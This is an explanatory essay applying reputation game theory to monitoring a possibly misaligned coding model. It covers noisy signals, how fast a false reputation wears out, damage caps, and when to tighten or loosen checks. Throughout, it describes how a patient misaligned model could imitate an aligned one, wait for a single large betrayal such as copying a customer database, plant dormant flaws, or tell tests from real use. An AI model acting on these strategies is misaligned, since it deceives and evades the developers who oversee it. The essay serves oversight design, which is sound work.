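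According to *Starting Small and Commitment*, good and bad types separate quickly in the best outcomes for partners who can commit to a plan, but not in the outcome that Watson's renegotiation condition selects. This is another argument for deciding in advance how checks will be relaxed, because an encouraging start is less informative when the developer is known to relax checks faster after one.

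People seem to discover the value of starting small on their own. Hua and Watson describe a 2019 experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which players chose the stakes for two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The players tended to put the smaller stakes first and used this to achieve cooperation. Experiments on people cannot show whether a language model would respond to a schedule of stakes as these theoretical models assume.

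### Why a false reputation wears out

The chain store's games have a last round. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proved that, under certain conditions, a misaligned model cannot imitate an aligned one for ever, even in a relationship with no fixed end.

Their example fits the shop if the two sides choose as follows, with the misaligned model's payoff first and the developer's second:

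| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaves | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Model misbehaves | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The misaligned model gains 1 by misbehaving, whatever the developer does, and gains 2 if the developer is loose instead of strict. The developer prefers to be loose with a model that behaves and strict with one that does not. If the developer knew the model was misaligned and they played the game only once, the model would misbehave, the developer would be strict, and each would get 1. The model can get more than this if it has a reputation for alignment.

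The theorem has four main conditions:

- The developer sees only noisy signals. Any signal is possible whatever the model does, but over time the frequencies would reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour.
- An aligned model always behaves in the same way, and the developer has a single best response to it.
- Given that response, a misaligned model would gain in the short run by behaving differently. This is what makes its good behaviour "not credible".
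- The misaligned model values later gains less than present ones.

If the model is misaligned, the developer's probability that it is aligned eventually falls to zero. This holds in every equilibrium, with probability 1.

The proof works by contradiction. If a developer updates by Bayes' rule, their belief eventually settles. Suppose it settles at a level where alignment still seems possible. New signals must then have stopped carrying information, so the developer must expect a misaligned model to behave almost exactly as an aligned one would. The developer therefore uses the loose setting and will keep using it, because no single signal now changes their belief much. A misaligned model can eventually infer this. Misbehaving once would bring it an immediate gain and barely damage its reputation, so it misbehaves, which contradicts the developer's expectation that it would behave like an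 aligned model.

One act of misbehaviour may barely raise a developer's suspicion. Suppose a bad signal follows 10% of good behaviour and 20% of misbehaviour, and the developer expects a misaligned model to misbehave on 1% of tasks. One bad signal then raises the developer's credence that the model is misaligned from 10% to only 10.09%. But if the model keeps misbehaving on 1% of tasks, 10.1% of its signals will be bad instead of 10%, and the developer will be able to detect that difference by counting enough signals.

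Noisy monitoring eventually reveals a misaligned model because the model has an incentive to misbehave when a single lapse might not expose it. If monitoring is perfect and any lapse would expose the model, it can behave well indefinitely, and the developer never learns that it is misaligned.

### How long the long run is

The theorem offers only limited reassurance, because a deployment may end long before the reputation disappears. In the example with 10.1% bad signals, it would take roughly 400,000 tasks on average to raise the credence from 10% to about 53%. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to sufficiently long finite games. It also shows that the result holds when the other side keeps its beliefs private, so the developer would not lose this protection by keeping the suspicion scores secret.

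The time needed depends on how patient the model is. In the example with the two settings, a patient enough player behaves well for a long time before its reputation wears out. Cripps and colleagues note that their argument fails for a player who does not discount the future, because a tiny change in reputation can then matter a great deal over an endless horizon. The theorem therefore offers the least protection against a model that cares about distant results as much as immediate ones, which is the kind that would be best at waiting.

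The theorem also assumes that every round is the same. Its misaligned player reveals itself through many small lapses of about equal value. A coding model may have thousands of chances to spoil a page layout and one chance to copy the whole customer database. If it ignores the small chances, copying the database may be the first evidence of misalignment the developer gets.

The theorem assumes that the player's type is fixed at the start. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type, such as the type changing from time to time. New versions of a model would renew that uncertainty, and a misaligned version could benefit from it.

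### The work done while waiting

A misaligned model that is waiting to attack still writes good refund buttons, as long as it imitates an aligned model properly. With the loose setting, the shop completes 88.5% of its tasks correctly, compared with 60% using only the trusted model. It therefore completes 285 more tasks correctly out of every 1,000, whether the model is aligned or only imitating an aligned one.

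Suppose the model might betray the developer once, after which the developer would notice and withdraw it, and that limits on its access cap the damage at the equivalent of 1,000 completed tasks. If the developer sees a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, the expected loss is 100 tasks, which the extra work offsets after about 350 tasks. Even if the developer were certain that the model was misaligned, the extra work would offset the loss after about 3,500 tasks. If the damage could reach the equivalent of a million tasks, breaking even at 10% would take about 350,000 tasks.

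The cap on damage is therefore more useful to the developer than a guess about when the betrayal will come. It works however long the model waits, and it does not require the developer to learn anything. But it has to stay in place, because if a clean record leads the developer to give the model wider access, the model's useful work will have given it the chance for a larger betrayal.

The calculation also assumes that the model is really waiting, and has not already planted flaws that stay inactive until a certain date.

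### When to tighten and when to loosen

A developer can allow for patience by dividing their credence in misalignment between a careless model and a patient one. Suppose the shop's 10% is split equally between a careless model, which the developer would catch on 0.05% of tasks, and a patient one that never misbehaves at the current stakes. 6,000 clean tasks would nearly rule out the careless model but not the patient one, so the total credence in misalignment would be about 5.5% instead of the 0.6% calculated earlier. Further clean tasks could never bring it below about 5.3%.

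This makes little difference for the shop's ordinary work, because the loose setting is better there at any credence below 15%. For work where the harms are ten times as large, that threshold is 1.5%. A developer who ignored the opponent's possible patience would switch that work to the loose setting after 6,000 clean tasks, but one who allowed for it would keep the strict setting no matter how long the clean record grew.

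An alarm is still informative. If it is five times as likely from the careless model as from an aligned one, and no more likely from the patient model than from an aligned one, it raises the credence from 10% to 25%, enough to justify the strict setting. The developer should therefore tighten promptly after an alarm, even though a lack of alarms provides little information about a patient model. Facts outside the record can also justify tightening. If the model is about to gain access to the payment system, or to be replaced, a misaligned model may soon have no reason to wait.

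A clean record is a reason to loosen checks on similar work. If a model has written page layouts for a year under checks that would have caught a flaw, the developer can reasonably check its layouts less often. The same record supports at most a small increase in the stakes of the work the model is given. Some random checks should continue at every level of stakes, because a misaligned model that knew it would never be checked again would have no reason to keep imitating a trustworthy one.

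*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) gives some support for relaxing in this limited way. It models trust as reduced monitoring, where a player watches its partner until the partner has cooperated often enough and then checks only occasionally. This strategy did well in simulated competition, even against players designed to build trust and then exploit it. But in the model, lost trust never returns and all players have similar cognitive abilities.

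To justify looser checks on payment code, the developer needs evidence from situations where a misaligned model would have had something comparable to gain. A realistic copy of the shop could provide it, if the model cannot tell the copy from the real shop. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) discusses a simple model of testing in which enough test tasks make the expected harm as small as the evaluator likes, and notes that this no longer holds if the AI can sometimes be sure that it is in real use. A developer who cannot rule this out should keep replacing or closely checking suspicious payment code, even if the model has produced faultless page layouts for years.
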